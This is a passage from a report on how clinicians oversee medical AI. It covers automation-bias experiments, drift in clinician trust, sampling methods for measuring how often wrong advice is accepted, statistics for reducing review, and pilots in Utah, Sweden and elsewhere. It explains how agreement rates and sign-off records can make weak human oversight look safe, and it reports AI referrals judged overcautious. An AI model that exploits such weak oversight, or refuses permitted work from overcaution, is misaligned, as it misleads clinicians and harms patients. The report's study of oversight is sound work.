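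It also casts doubt on the common survey question of how much clinicians trust AI in general. Participants' general trust at the start did not clearly predict how they rated particular recommendations, although those who said at the start that they wanted to use AI in their practice gave higher ratings throughout. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 11 measured clinicians' attitudes to AI, or their confidence in their own ability, beforehand. These measures usually predicted how often clinicians accepted advice, but none of the studies tested whether they predicted how well clinicians performed. A survey before a pilot may therefore show which clinicians will accept most recommendations without showing which will catch errors.

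A rating scale also has no correct answer, since nobody can say whether a system that is right 90% of the time deserves a five or a six. A hospital that wants ratings should ask clinicians for the percentage chance that each recommendation is right. If they give about 90% for 100 recommendations and 70 turn out to be right, they are overconfident in the system by about 20 percentage points.

### Experiments with wrong advice

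*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on wrong advice. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard code that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

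| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that tested them only on correct suggestions would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others, but still less than half the time. That group had only five radiologists, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), an announcement from RSNA, which publishes the journal.

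Because all the radiologists saw a suggestion for every mammogram, the results can't show how many of the 12 they would have got wrong unaided, and some of the fall in accuracy may be due to harder images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because its nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The study is small, but it supports the finding that experience helps readers reject wrong suggestions.

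*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) measured how people respond to a real AI system's mixture of right and wrong answers, which neither of the studies above did. It tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, most of them in the UK and Ireland. Each person received three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. They decided whether there was an abnormality, then saw a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and then the AI's answer with its percentage confidence. The AI had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations, and it gave one wrong answer with 99.3% confidence.

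Participants' accuracy rose from 49% to 63% when the AI's advice was right and fell from 62% to 58% when it was wrong. With wrong advice, the students lost about ten points and the qualified radiographers about four. Participants had done better unaided on the cases the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so the AI's mistakes were often on images that people could read. Human review has most to offer in such cases, but the wrong advice still seems to have led participants to abandon some correct answers. More than 40% of participants took part on a mobile phone, which probably explains some of the low scores.

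The students also reported changing their minds more often, after 33% of the AI's answers compared with 19% for the qualified radiographers. Both groups gained about 13 to 15 points when the AI was right, so the students' extra switching did not help them more in those cases, and it did them more harm when the advice was bad.

Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, seem to have found a much stronger effect of clinicians' training. Their software suggests a diagnosis and highlights behaviour in a child's records that matches the diagnostic criteria for autism. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each decided whether to refer four children for an autism assessment, using the software for two of them. When the software was wrong, the trainees were right 0% of the time and the qualified clinicians 67%.

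These percentages are based on only four decisions in one case and six in the other. Four people tossing coins would all be wrong one time in sixteen. The software was wrong about two children, and the records of one still contained a sentence stating that the child had autism, which the researchers had meant to remove. Only two of six clinicians gave the right answer for that child when they saw the software's wrong suggestion, and three of six did without the software, so some probably hadn't read the records closely in either case.

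The clinicians' confidence is more informative because it covers all 42 decisions made with the software. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.40 when the software was wrong and 1.31 when it was right. A hospital that sent only low-confidence decisions for a second opinion would probably have missed many of these errors.

In the wider literature, experience protects less against wrong AI advice than these studies suggest. Jackson and colleagues found ten studies comparing how experts and other clinicians act on AI advice. Experts followed it less often in five, and there was no clear difference in the other five. Two studies found that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. The reviewers suggest that experts' lower trust may be roughly appropriate, since they have less to gain from AI. But a senior doctor who rejects more advice, right or wrong, will catch more errors and also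 reject more good advice. A hospital that gives sign-off to its most experienced staff should still measure how often they accept correct advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

Few studies collect enough data to explain such differences. Jackson and colleagues found that 33 of the 45 studies measured performance, 20 attitudes and 18 decisions, but only five measured all three. If a study reports only that AI did not improve diagnoses, readers can't tell whether clinicians ignored good advice or followed bad advice. Hospitals need better alerts or coaching, as at Penda Health, if clinicians ignore good advice, and closer checking if they follow bad advice.

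### How trust changes with use

*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, distinguishes clinicians' initial trust from the trust they maintain through experience. Initial trust comes from reputation, training and the supplier's figures. Later trust should come from the system's record in the clinic, but clinicians often see only part of that record because nobody tells them which of the recommendations they accepted were wrong.

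In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the first four recommendations were right and the next two wrong. In one of the two series of cases, the average trust rating rose from 5.0 to 5.4 over the first four, then fell to 3.6 at the first wrong one. Participants gave that lower rating before they learned that the advice was wrong, so they were reacting to the advice itself. But across both series, 28 of the 68 participants accepted the first wrong recommendation. Ratings ended at 3.2 in the series described above and recovered to 4.3 in the other, although both contained the same number of errors. The cases, the order of the later errors and the time limit all differed, so the study can't show which of these caused the difference in ratings.

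Clinicians may also react too strongly to one memorable mistake. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust collapsed after an error even though the system was still performing as well as expected. Suppose a system has made ten errors in 200 recommendations, a rate of 5%. One more error raises the rate to about 5.5%, which is no reason to stop using the system, but the error may be a reason to distrust it in similar cases. If the system recommended penicillin to a patient whose allergy appeared in a scanned letter, clinicians should check scanned letters afterwards but have no new reason to doubt its reading of blood results. A hospital can help by telling staff what caused an error and which patients it could affect.

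Trust also depends on the kind of error the AI makes. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*, pharmacists used an AI system that checked whether a bottle contained the right pills. Their trust fell when the AI rejected a correctly filled bottle, but one pharmacist explained that approving a wrong one would reduce trust more, because the AI was there to encourage caution. When the display also showed the AI's uncertainty, the pharmacists' trust in each case depended less on the previous case. This is probably an improvement, because a mistake about one bottle is weak evidence about whether the AI will be wrong about the next.

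Clinicians may not notice when a system gets worse without making an obvious mistake. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal, with advice from an AI. Participants were told that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

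Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% to 58%, but their average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Each recording had two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants must have accepted about 42% of its advice in that block. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, though 18 said so when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed.

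Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer. Their unaided accuracy stayed about the same, but they became less confident in it. They may have taken the growing disagreement with a supposedly excellent system as a sign that they were getting worse. Answering first did not protect their accuracy after they saw the advice, which was 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for participants who saw the advice first.

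A real system would rarely fail so completely or so fast, and in a clinic other test results might expose the problem. The closest everyday equivalent is a software update in which the supplier replaces the model but leaves the screen unchanged. Clinicians will probably carry over the trust they had in the old model. Distrust can carry over too. Choudhury and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people who had used a poor system were slow to regain trust when it improved. A hospital should therefore tell clinicians when the model changes, show them how the new version did in silent testing, and measure both acceptance rates again.

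Few studies have followed real clinicians for months or years. Only one of the 45 studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues measured change over time, and it lasted two weeks. Clinicians' adherence to guidelines rose steadily during that period, but adherence doesn't show whether they were rejecting wrong advice.

*A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) covers 67 papers on decision support in hospitals, from the first days of use to 18 years later. Clinicians rarely raised concerns about the accuracy of the data going into a system until it had been in use for seven to 12 months. In studies two to five years after introduction, they often described combining the advice with their own judgement and rejecting it when the two disagreed. Newton and colleagues think this supports the theory that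 users learn a system's limits with practice.

That is encouraging, but the studies at two to five years mostly examined different systems from those at six months. Hospitals may have switched off the worst systems before anyone could study them for that long. Most of the systems followed fixed rules, and only 15 of the 67 papers clearly involved AI. A clinician can learn that a rule-based alert ignores kidney function and rely on that knowledge for years, but a language model's weaknesses are less regular and may change with the next version. None of the papers examined how new staff learn to use a system that their colleagues already know. In a hospital where junior doctors rotate every few months, average trust could resemble that of experienced users even if many of the people signing off are new to the system.

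### Whether staged cases exaggerate the problem

Suppliers and some clinicians object that these experiments say little about real care, because researchers fill them with errors and leave out the patient. The first part of the objection is clearly true:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Origin of the wrong advice | Decisions when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 mammograms | Researchers | 20% to 46% correct, depending on experience |
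| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 cases | Researchers, using a language model | 50% accepted the advice |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 examinations | A real AI system | 58% correct, down from 62% unaided |
| Leroy and colleagues | 2 of 8 children's cases | A real AI system | 4 of 10 correct |
| Schlicker and colleagues | 20 of 40 recordings | Researchers | 58% correct when all advice was wrong |

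The advice in these experiments was wrong in a quarter to half of cases, an error rate no hospital would knowingly accept. Clinicians could over-rely on a good system more often than these participants did, because people who keep meeting bad advice have good reason to become suspicious. Choudhury and colleagues also told participants after each case whether the advice had been wrong. A clinician who sees one error a week, and never hears about the ones they missed, has less reason to be alert.

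Researchers can test part of this directly. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Half of the mammograms were from women with cancer. The researchers also had the assessments radiologists had made of the same images in routine screening, where cancer is rare. A hospital could do something similar by putting old cases into a test set and comparing clinicians' answers with their original decisions.

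A stronger objection is that the experiments have no patient present. A clinician in a real consultation can ask another question, repeat a measurement or see that the patient looks too ill for the suggested diagnosis. They are also responsible for the result, whereas a participant in an online study loses ten points for a mistake. On the other hand, participants usually don't have to deal with phone calls, a queue of patients or someone waiting for a bed. The experiments are closer to real work when sign-off is remote, as at the Al-Ahsa clinic, where the reviewer doesn't see the patient either.

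*Augmentation or erosion?* contrasts the mammography experiment with MASAI, a large Swedish screening trial in which radiologists using a real AI system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. This shows that screening worked better overall with AI, but not how often radiologists followed the AI when it was wrong, so trials like this one don't contradict the experiments. If a system is right 98% of the time, clinicians who accept everything it suggests will also be right 98% of the time, but they will catch none of its errors.

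The experiments are most useful for showing that over-reliance is possible, who may be most prone to it and why ratings can't replace measuring decisions. To measure its own rate of over-reliance, a hospital needs data from its own reviewers.

### Measuring acceptance in a live pilot

The pilot's log records whether clinicians accepted, changed or rejected each recommendation and how long they took, but not whether the recommendation was right. Hospitals tend to investigate overrides because they are few and easy to find, but overrides include only the errors that clinicians noticed. The errors they accepted are a small share of all accepted recommendations, which far outnumber the overrides.

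A hospital can estimate both acceptance rates without scoring everything. Suppose the pilot has produced 2,000 recommendations, of which clinicians accepted 1,860 and overrode 140. An independent panel scores all 140 overridden recommendations and a random sixth of the accepted ones, 310 cases:

| | Total | Scored by the panel | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 140 | 140 | 50 | 50 |
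| Accepted | 1,860 | 310 | 25 | 150 |

The system therefore made about 200 errors, and clinicians accepted about 150 of them, or 75%. They also accepted about 1,710 of the 1,800 correct recommendations, or 95%. Allowing for sampling error, the share of wrong advice accepted is probably between 67% and 81%. The panel scored 450 cases instead of all 2,000. If the hospital had checked only the overrides, it would have found the roughly 50 errors that clinicians caught but missed the 150 or so that they accepted.

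The panel should score the recommendations without knowing which ones clinicians overrode. Afterwards it needs a way to ask clinicians about disputed overrides, because the reason for an override may not be in the record. This could be true of some of the rejected alerts in Kenya.

Field data can't easily show whether clinicians have become better at reviewing the system's advice. If they accept 75% of wrong advice in the first month and 50% in the sixth, they may have improved, the system's remaining errors may have become easier to spot, or the patients may have changed. A hospital can test this by planting a small set of cases, matched for difficulty, in the first, sixth and twelfth months. If reviewers catch the same share of planted errors each time, the improvement in the live figures probably comes from changes in the software or the patients.

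Planted cases also help when the system is so accurate that the sample contains very few real errors. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a set of 2,000 includes only about 20 errors, and a random sixth of the accepted recommendations might contain two or three. The hospital would know that the system is usually right but have almost no evidence on whether its clinicians could tell when it is wrong.

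## Deciding when less review is justified

After running a supervised pilot for some months, a hospital can extend the system to more conditions or sites while clinicians still sign every recommendation. The hospital can also have clinicians review only a sample of recommendations, or let recommendations take effect without prior review.

| Change | What the pilot leaves unknown | Evidence to ask for | Who should decide |
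|---|---|---|---|
| More conditions | How accurate the system is on the new ones | A silent trial, then full review, for each new condition | The hospital's safety committee, after checking that the product's authorisation covers the condition |
| More sites | Whether patients, equipment or records differ | Local validation at each site | The new site's clinical leaders |
| Review of a sample | How many errors reviewers were preventing | The AI's error rate before review, and a non-inferiority result | A committee independent of the project team, and the regulator if its approval assumes sign-off |
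| No prior review | How often rare, serious errors happen | The same evidence from far more cases, and a quick way to find patients who come to harm | The regulator and the hospital's board |

The team that ran the pilot should present the evidence but not decide whether to reduce review, because it has usually spent a year trying to make the system succeed. Penda Health's own team found no unsafe advice when it audited AI Consult, but an outside panel later found some. The hospital may not be free to reduce review, since the approval rules described earlier often require a clinician's decision.

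### How many clean cases are enough

If clinicians review 250 recommendations and find no serious error, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is still about 1.2%. If the system makes a serious error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is about 3/*n*, the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%.

| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper limit on the rate | Serious errors a year at that rate, in 10,000 recommendations |
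|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true error rate may be much lower than the limit, but the cases don't prove it. Supporting Synyi's claim that Dr. Hua's error rate is below 0.3% would take about 1,000 cases without an error. With one serious error in *n* cases, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or about 0.5% for 1,000 cases.

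The formula assumes that reviewers noticed every serious error. If they notice only 60% of them, the limit becomes 5/*n*, so 250 clean cases give a limit of 2% instead of 1.2%. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If 250 prescriptions went to only 100 patients, and the software tends to repeat its mistakes with the same patient, the evidence is closer to what 100 cases would provide.

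A hospital can also overestimate a system's safety by restarting the count after each error. A system with a 1% rate of serious errors has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 cases without one. But if the hospital keeps testing until it gets 300 cases in a row without a serious error, the same system will eventually pass, on average after about 1,900 cases. The hospital should set the number of cases in advance and include every error in the result. If the supplier changes the model, the count has to start again, because the earlier cases tested a different system.

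### Non-inferiority and its margin

Zero errors is too strict a standard for most treatment decisions, because clinicians make mistakes too. A hospital can instead ask whether less review is non-inferior to full review. Suppose that 20 patients in 1,000 get the wrong treatment under full review, and the hospital would accept up to five more. The conclusion depends on the whole plausible range for the difference:

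| Extra wrong treatments per 1,000 with less review | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 fewer to 3 more | Non-inferior |
| 1 | 4 fewer to 6 more | Inconclusive |
| 3 | 2 more to 4 more | Non-inferior, although less review is worse |
| 9 | 6 more to 12 more | Worse by more than the margin |

The result in the second row doesn't show that the hospital can safely reduce review, though a supplier might describe it as "no significant difference". In the third row, less review clearly harms some patients and still passes the test, so the choice of margin needs at least as much scrutiny as the result.

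Before choosing a margin, the hospital should work out how much benefit review provides. If reviewers correct 30 errors in every 1,000 recommendations and introduce 10, review prevents a net 20 errors. With a margin of 20, the hospital could lose that entire benefit and still declare success. Drug trials often set the margin so that a new treatment must keep at least half of the old one's benefit, which here would mean a margin of at most 10. The margin should be smaller if the errors are dangerous, and could be larger if patients gain something substantial, such as treatment a week sooner. Patients should have a say in the margin because they bear the risk of a change that saves the hospital time.

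A smaller margin requires a larger trial. With a 2% error rate and a margin of five per 1,000, the hospital would need about 12,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing non-inferiority, assuming the two approaches are equal. With a margin of ten per 1,000, it would need about 3,100. Such a trial is easier to pass if it is run carelessly. If clinicians quietly check recommendations in the group meant to go without review, the two groups will have similar results whatever the system's accuracy.

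A hospital can make a comparison with less work by using the pilot it has already run. Every case has an AI draft and a signed order, which differ only if the clinician made a change. A panel can score only the changed cases, without knowing which version came from the AI. Suppose clinicians changed 90 of 3,000 recommendations, and the panel finds that 30 changes corrected an error, 12 introduced one and 48 made no important difference. Without review there would have been 18 more errors, or six per 1,000, with a plausible range of about two to ten per 1,000. If the hospital's margin is five extra errors per 1,000, part of that range exceeds it, so the hospital should keep full review or collect more cases.

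This method can't show how people would behave once they knew no doctor was checking. A nurse who expects a doctor to read the draft may leave out a worry they would otherwise raise. Before relying on the result, the hospital should try reduced review with a randomly chosen group of patients.

### Why sign-off records mislead

Hospitals and suppliers often cite clinicians' agreement with the AI as evidence for reducing review, because the log already contains it. But agreement depends on the reviewers as well as the system. Here three groups of reviewers assess the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right:

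| Reviewers | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 882 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 91% |
| Less careful | 855 of 900 | 75 of 100 | 93% |
| Almost always approve | 896 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 99% |

The reviewers who miss the most errors agree with the AI most often. If the hospital had decided to reduce review once agreement reached 95%, only the group that misses nearly every error would have qualified.

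Clinicians who have seen the AI's answer can't serve as the reference standard, because some of them will have adopted its mistakes. Adding a second reviewer doesn't solve this if both see the AI's answer first.

Totals can also hide how little the hospital knows about each condition. If it reviews 950 sore throats and 50 ear infections and finds no serious errors, it can put an upper limit of 0.3% on the rate of serious errors for that mix of patients, but the limit for ear infections alone is about 6%.

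Before reducing review, a hospital should run a blinded comparison of the AI's plans and clinicians' plans on a random sample of cases. The software should select the cases before anyone sees the AI's recommendation. A clinician who can't see that recommendation then assesses each patient and writes a plan, and can ask further questions and look up test results. Two other clinicians score both plans without knowing which is the AI's, and a third settles disagreements. The hospital should sample each condition separately and take extra cases from groups in which an error would be most dangerous.

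Assessing and scoring 300 cases takes 125 hours, at 15 minutes per case for the assessment and five for each of the two scorers. Physicians could review more than 4,000 recommendations in that time, at the 106 seconds per decision seen in the sepsis experiment. A clinic that handles only a few thousand cases a year may therefore spend less time if it continues to review them all.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

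The US state of Utah has published unusually detailed plans for removing physician review in stages, although the service involved is run by a company, not a hospital. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes how the company, Doctronic, renews prescriptions online for $4 from a list of about 190 medicines. The service opened in January 2026 under a state programme that waives certain rules so that companies can test new technology.

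The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed the previous October, sets out the procedure. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The software checks a prescription database for a newer dose, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. It can't start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled drug, and it has to pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician.

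The original agreement had three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state has since tightened the first phase. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now moves to the next phase separately, only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 error-free renewals of allergy tablets provide almost no evidence about the safety of renewing blood thinners. If a group had no serious errors in its 250 prescriptions and the cases were independent, the upper limit on its serious error rate would be 1.2%.

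The groups may still be too broad. The drug list attached to the agreement puts cetirizine for allergies, albuterol for asthma and colchicine for gout in one class, "Inflammation/Pain". If the state uses those classes, a run of easy allergy renewals could end prior review for the gout medicine too. Counting prescriptions instead of patients also weakens the evidence, because one patient can account for several. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told reporters that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

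Doctronic's evidence before the launch came from a different task. The agreement cites a study, co-written by both company founders, of 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Choosing a treatment for a new complaint doesn't test whether software would detect that a patient should stop a medicine they have taken for years.

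### What Utah's agreement rates mean

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals to be overcautious.

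A second physician reviewed each renewal that the first did not approve, and the higher figure of 97% counts a case as agreement if either physician found the renewal appropriate. Out of 1,000 recommendations, the first physician would approve 910 and the second would approve about 60 of the other 90.

This procedure can only raise the agreement rate, because no second physician reviewed the 910 approvals. If second physicians had reviewed them and questioned 9%, both physicians would have supported the AI in only 828 cases, or 83%. A fair check would send a random sample of all the recommendations to a second physician.

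Utah's presentation to the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, adds that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. This comparison is useful because good doctors sometimes disagree about a renewal. But the reviewers were Doctronic's physicians. They also judged the renewals on the information the AI had gathered, so they could all agree on a renewal that a recent blood test would have ruled out.

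Some medicines on the list need such tests, including levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. Nonalgorithmic quotes a commentary in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Jaiswal and colleagues, who found no public evidence that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. Doctronic had argued in its original proposal to the state that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also compares the advantages of access to records with usual renewal practice across the US. This comparison is fair for repeat hay fever tablets but less convincing for heart failure, where a patient's usual clinic could at least look up the last potassium result.

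By September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic summarised. If only completed requests count towards the threshold of 250, at most two groups of medicines could have reached it. In 13 reviewed renewals with safety concerns, both physicians disagreed with the AI. The number reviewed is unclear, so the rate could be from about 0.6% of all requests to more than 2% of the AI's completed renewals. The severity of the 13 cases matters more than the rate, but the summary doesn't give it.

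About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. By Doctronic's own analysis, disagreements between the AI and physicians carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state had no robust evidence of benefit at that point. It has since started an outside evaluation, and Nonalgorithmic reports that ten clinicians have volunteered for it.

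### Who decides in Utah

Doctors had little say at first. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that the head of the state's medical licensing board said its members learned of the programme from the news. A five-member board of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing it. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's suspension in a letter, arguing that every refill requires reassessment and that patients who keep refilling without it may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that physicians were still reviewing every refill. This answered the immediate concern but not the licensing board's objection to the later phases. The two sides have since formed a working group.

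The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now says that pilots advance "on evidence, not on schedule", and that a pilot that misses a benchmark does not advance. Doctronic's original proposal listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but gave no pass mark. The office has stricter rules for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric medicines, and requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. However, inattentive reviewers would make these thresholds easier to meet, because they are based on agreement.

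Utah has also allowed software to start treatment. Nolla Health's app can prescribe creams and gels for mild to moderate acne in adults. In October, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) described the plan for physician review. A physician would approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, then check prescriptions daily after they were issued for the next 500. After that, physicians would check a weekly sample. The state's own description differs. It says two physicians approve each early prescription, and the last stage uses monthly samples of at least 10%.

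A hundred cases without an error can only rule out error rates above about 3%. That limit would be far too high for heart medicines, but it may be acceptable for acne creams because serious harm is unlikely and patients can stop using them. The state also excludes children, pregnant or breastfeeding women and people with severe acne. Before Nolla can reduce review, the app must show at least 95% agreement with physicians and must not have missed any of these exclusions. The second requirement provides better evidence because anyone can check a missed pregnancy against a fixed rule, without relying on a reviewer's agreement with the AI. After a severe adverse event, the company must return to full physician review.

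Doctronic hopes to add injectable medicines, and its other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals after reviewers found the AI overcautious. The requests that the AI now refers to physicians are probably harder than those it approves, so the current agreement rate would not apply to them. TechTarget cites a warning by Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, that suppliers may make significant changes after adoption without the same scrutiny. The state could prevent this by treating each change of threshold as a new system and requiring review of another 250 cases.

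### From two radiologists to one in Sweden

The best evidence for reducing review comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomised 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

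The final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), compared interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The number of cancers found at screening could not show on its own that less review was safe, because it leaves out missed cancers.

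| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | About 80% | About 74% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, based on the rates in HealthDay (2026). Given the number of cases, the plausible range runs from about 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's non-inferiority margin was a 20% increase, so the result was narrowly non-inferior. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the saving in workload.

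A 20% margin allows only about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women, but it would be much too loose for a task with frequent errors. If clinicians treated 10% of patients wrongly, a 20% increase would mean 2,000 more wrong treatments per 100,000 patients.

The researchers said the study "was not powered to show superiority" (quoted in Diagnostic Imaging, 2026), although several headlines presented the 12% reduction as established. There were also fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 compared with 59, which is encouraging, but these numbers are small too. Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

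The MASAI researchers say the findings could justify using AI in screening programmes, particularly where staff are short, according to ecancer. That seems right for programmes that now use two readers, but those with only one reader per scan have no second reading to remove. A radiologist still read every mammogram in MASAI with the AI's help, so the trial doesn't show that software could dismiss the low-risk ones without a radiologist.

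MASAI is still a good model for hospitals. The researchers randomised patients, set a non-inferiority margin, waited two years for missed cancers to appear and focused radiologists' time on the scans most likely to show disease.

### Software that reads eyes, chests and skin alone

Some AI systems already give results without a clinician's review. The longest-established kind screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The FDA authorised the first, IDx-DR, in 2018. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year.

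Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested AI software for diabetic retinopathy on 900 people at ten primary care sites. An independent reading centre judged each patient's eyes using more detailed images than the software received. Sensitivity was 87% and specificity 91%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% that the researchers had set in advance. This is much better evidence than a record of clinician sign-offs, because the reference standard didn't depend on the AI or on anyone who had seen its answer.

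The system still missed about one case in eight. That can be acceptable because retinopathy usually develops slowly, patients are due another test in a year, and many of them would otherwise have no eye examination. In a US trial of 164 young people with diabetes, Wolf and colleagues (2024) found that everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist had an examination within six months. At these attendance rates, the software would find about 87 of every 100 patients with retinopathy, while even a specialist who never missed a case would find only 22.

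ChestLink, chest X-ray software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report X-rays on its own, but only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. Radiologists report the rest. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals, using specialist chest radiologists' readings as the reference standard. The software flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72% for the hospitals' original reports.

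The software would have reported only 130 X-rays on its own, however, and ten of those were abnormal, including one with a critical finding. Nearly 8% of the unsupervised reports would have been wrong, despite the software's excellent sensitivity, because 72% of the patients had abnormal X-rays. The share would be much lower among healthier patients, such as people having pre-employment checks. One critical error in 130 reports gives an upper limit of 3.6% for the critical error rate, so a hospital would want many more of these reports before relying on the software. The software would also save little work, since radiologists would still have to read more than nine in ten of the X-rays.

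The British health service uses Skin Analytics' DERM software to assess photographs of suspicious moles. Hospitals can use it to remove patients with harmless moles from the urgent cancer queue without a dermatologist's review. In May 2025, NICE, which advises the health service on new technology, recommended that hospitals be allowed to use DERM for three years while they collect more evidence. It wanted more data on people with black or brown skin, in whom skin cancer is rarer and there is less evidence.

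An early test of DERM by Phillips and colleagues (2019) covered 514 patients at UK hospitals and used biopsies as the reference standard for suspicious moles. The AUC for melanoma was 0.90 with photographs from one smartphone and 0.86 with another, so a hospital that changes its cameras should test the software again. In routine use, biopsies can't settle every case because doctors don't biopsy moles that look harmless. To find the melanomas that DERM misses, a hospital would need a dermatologist to examine a random sample of the patients the software clears, and would have to check cancer records a year or two later.

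### What full review costs and what it catches

The systems that operate without clinician review all produce a narrow result from a standard kind of image and send doubtful cases to a specialist. A language model that proposes a diagnosis and treatment for any patient with a cough has no comparable record. Still, the case for reviewing everything is weaker than it first appears.

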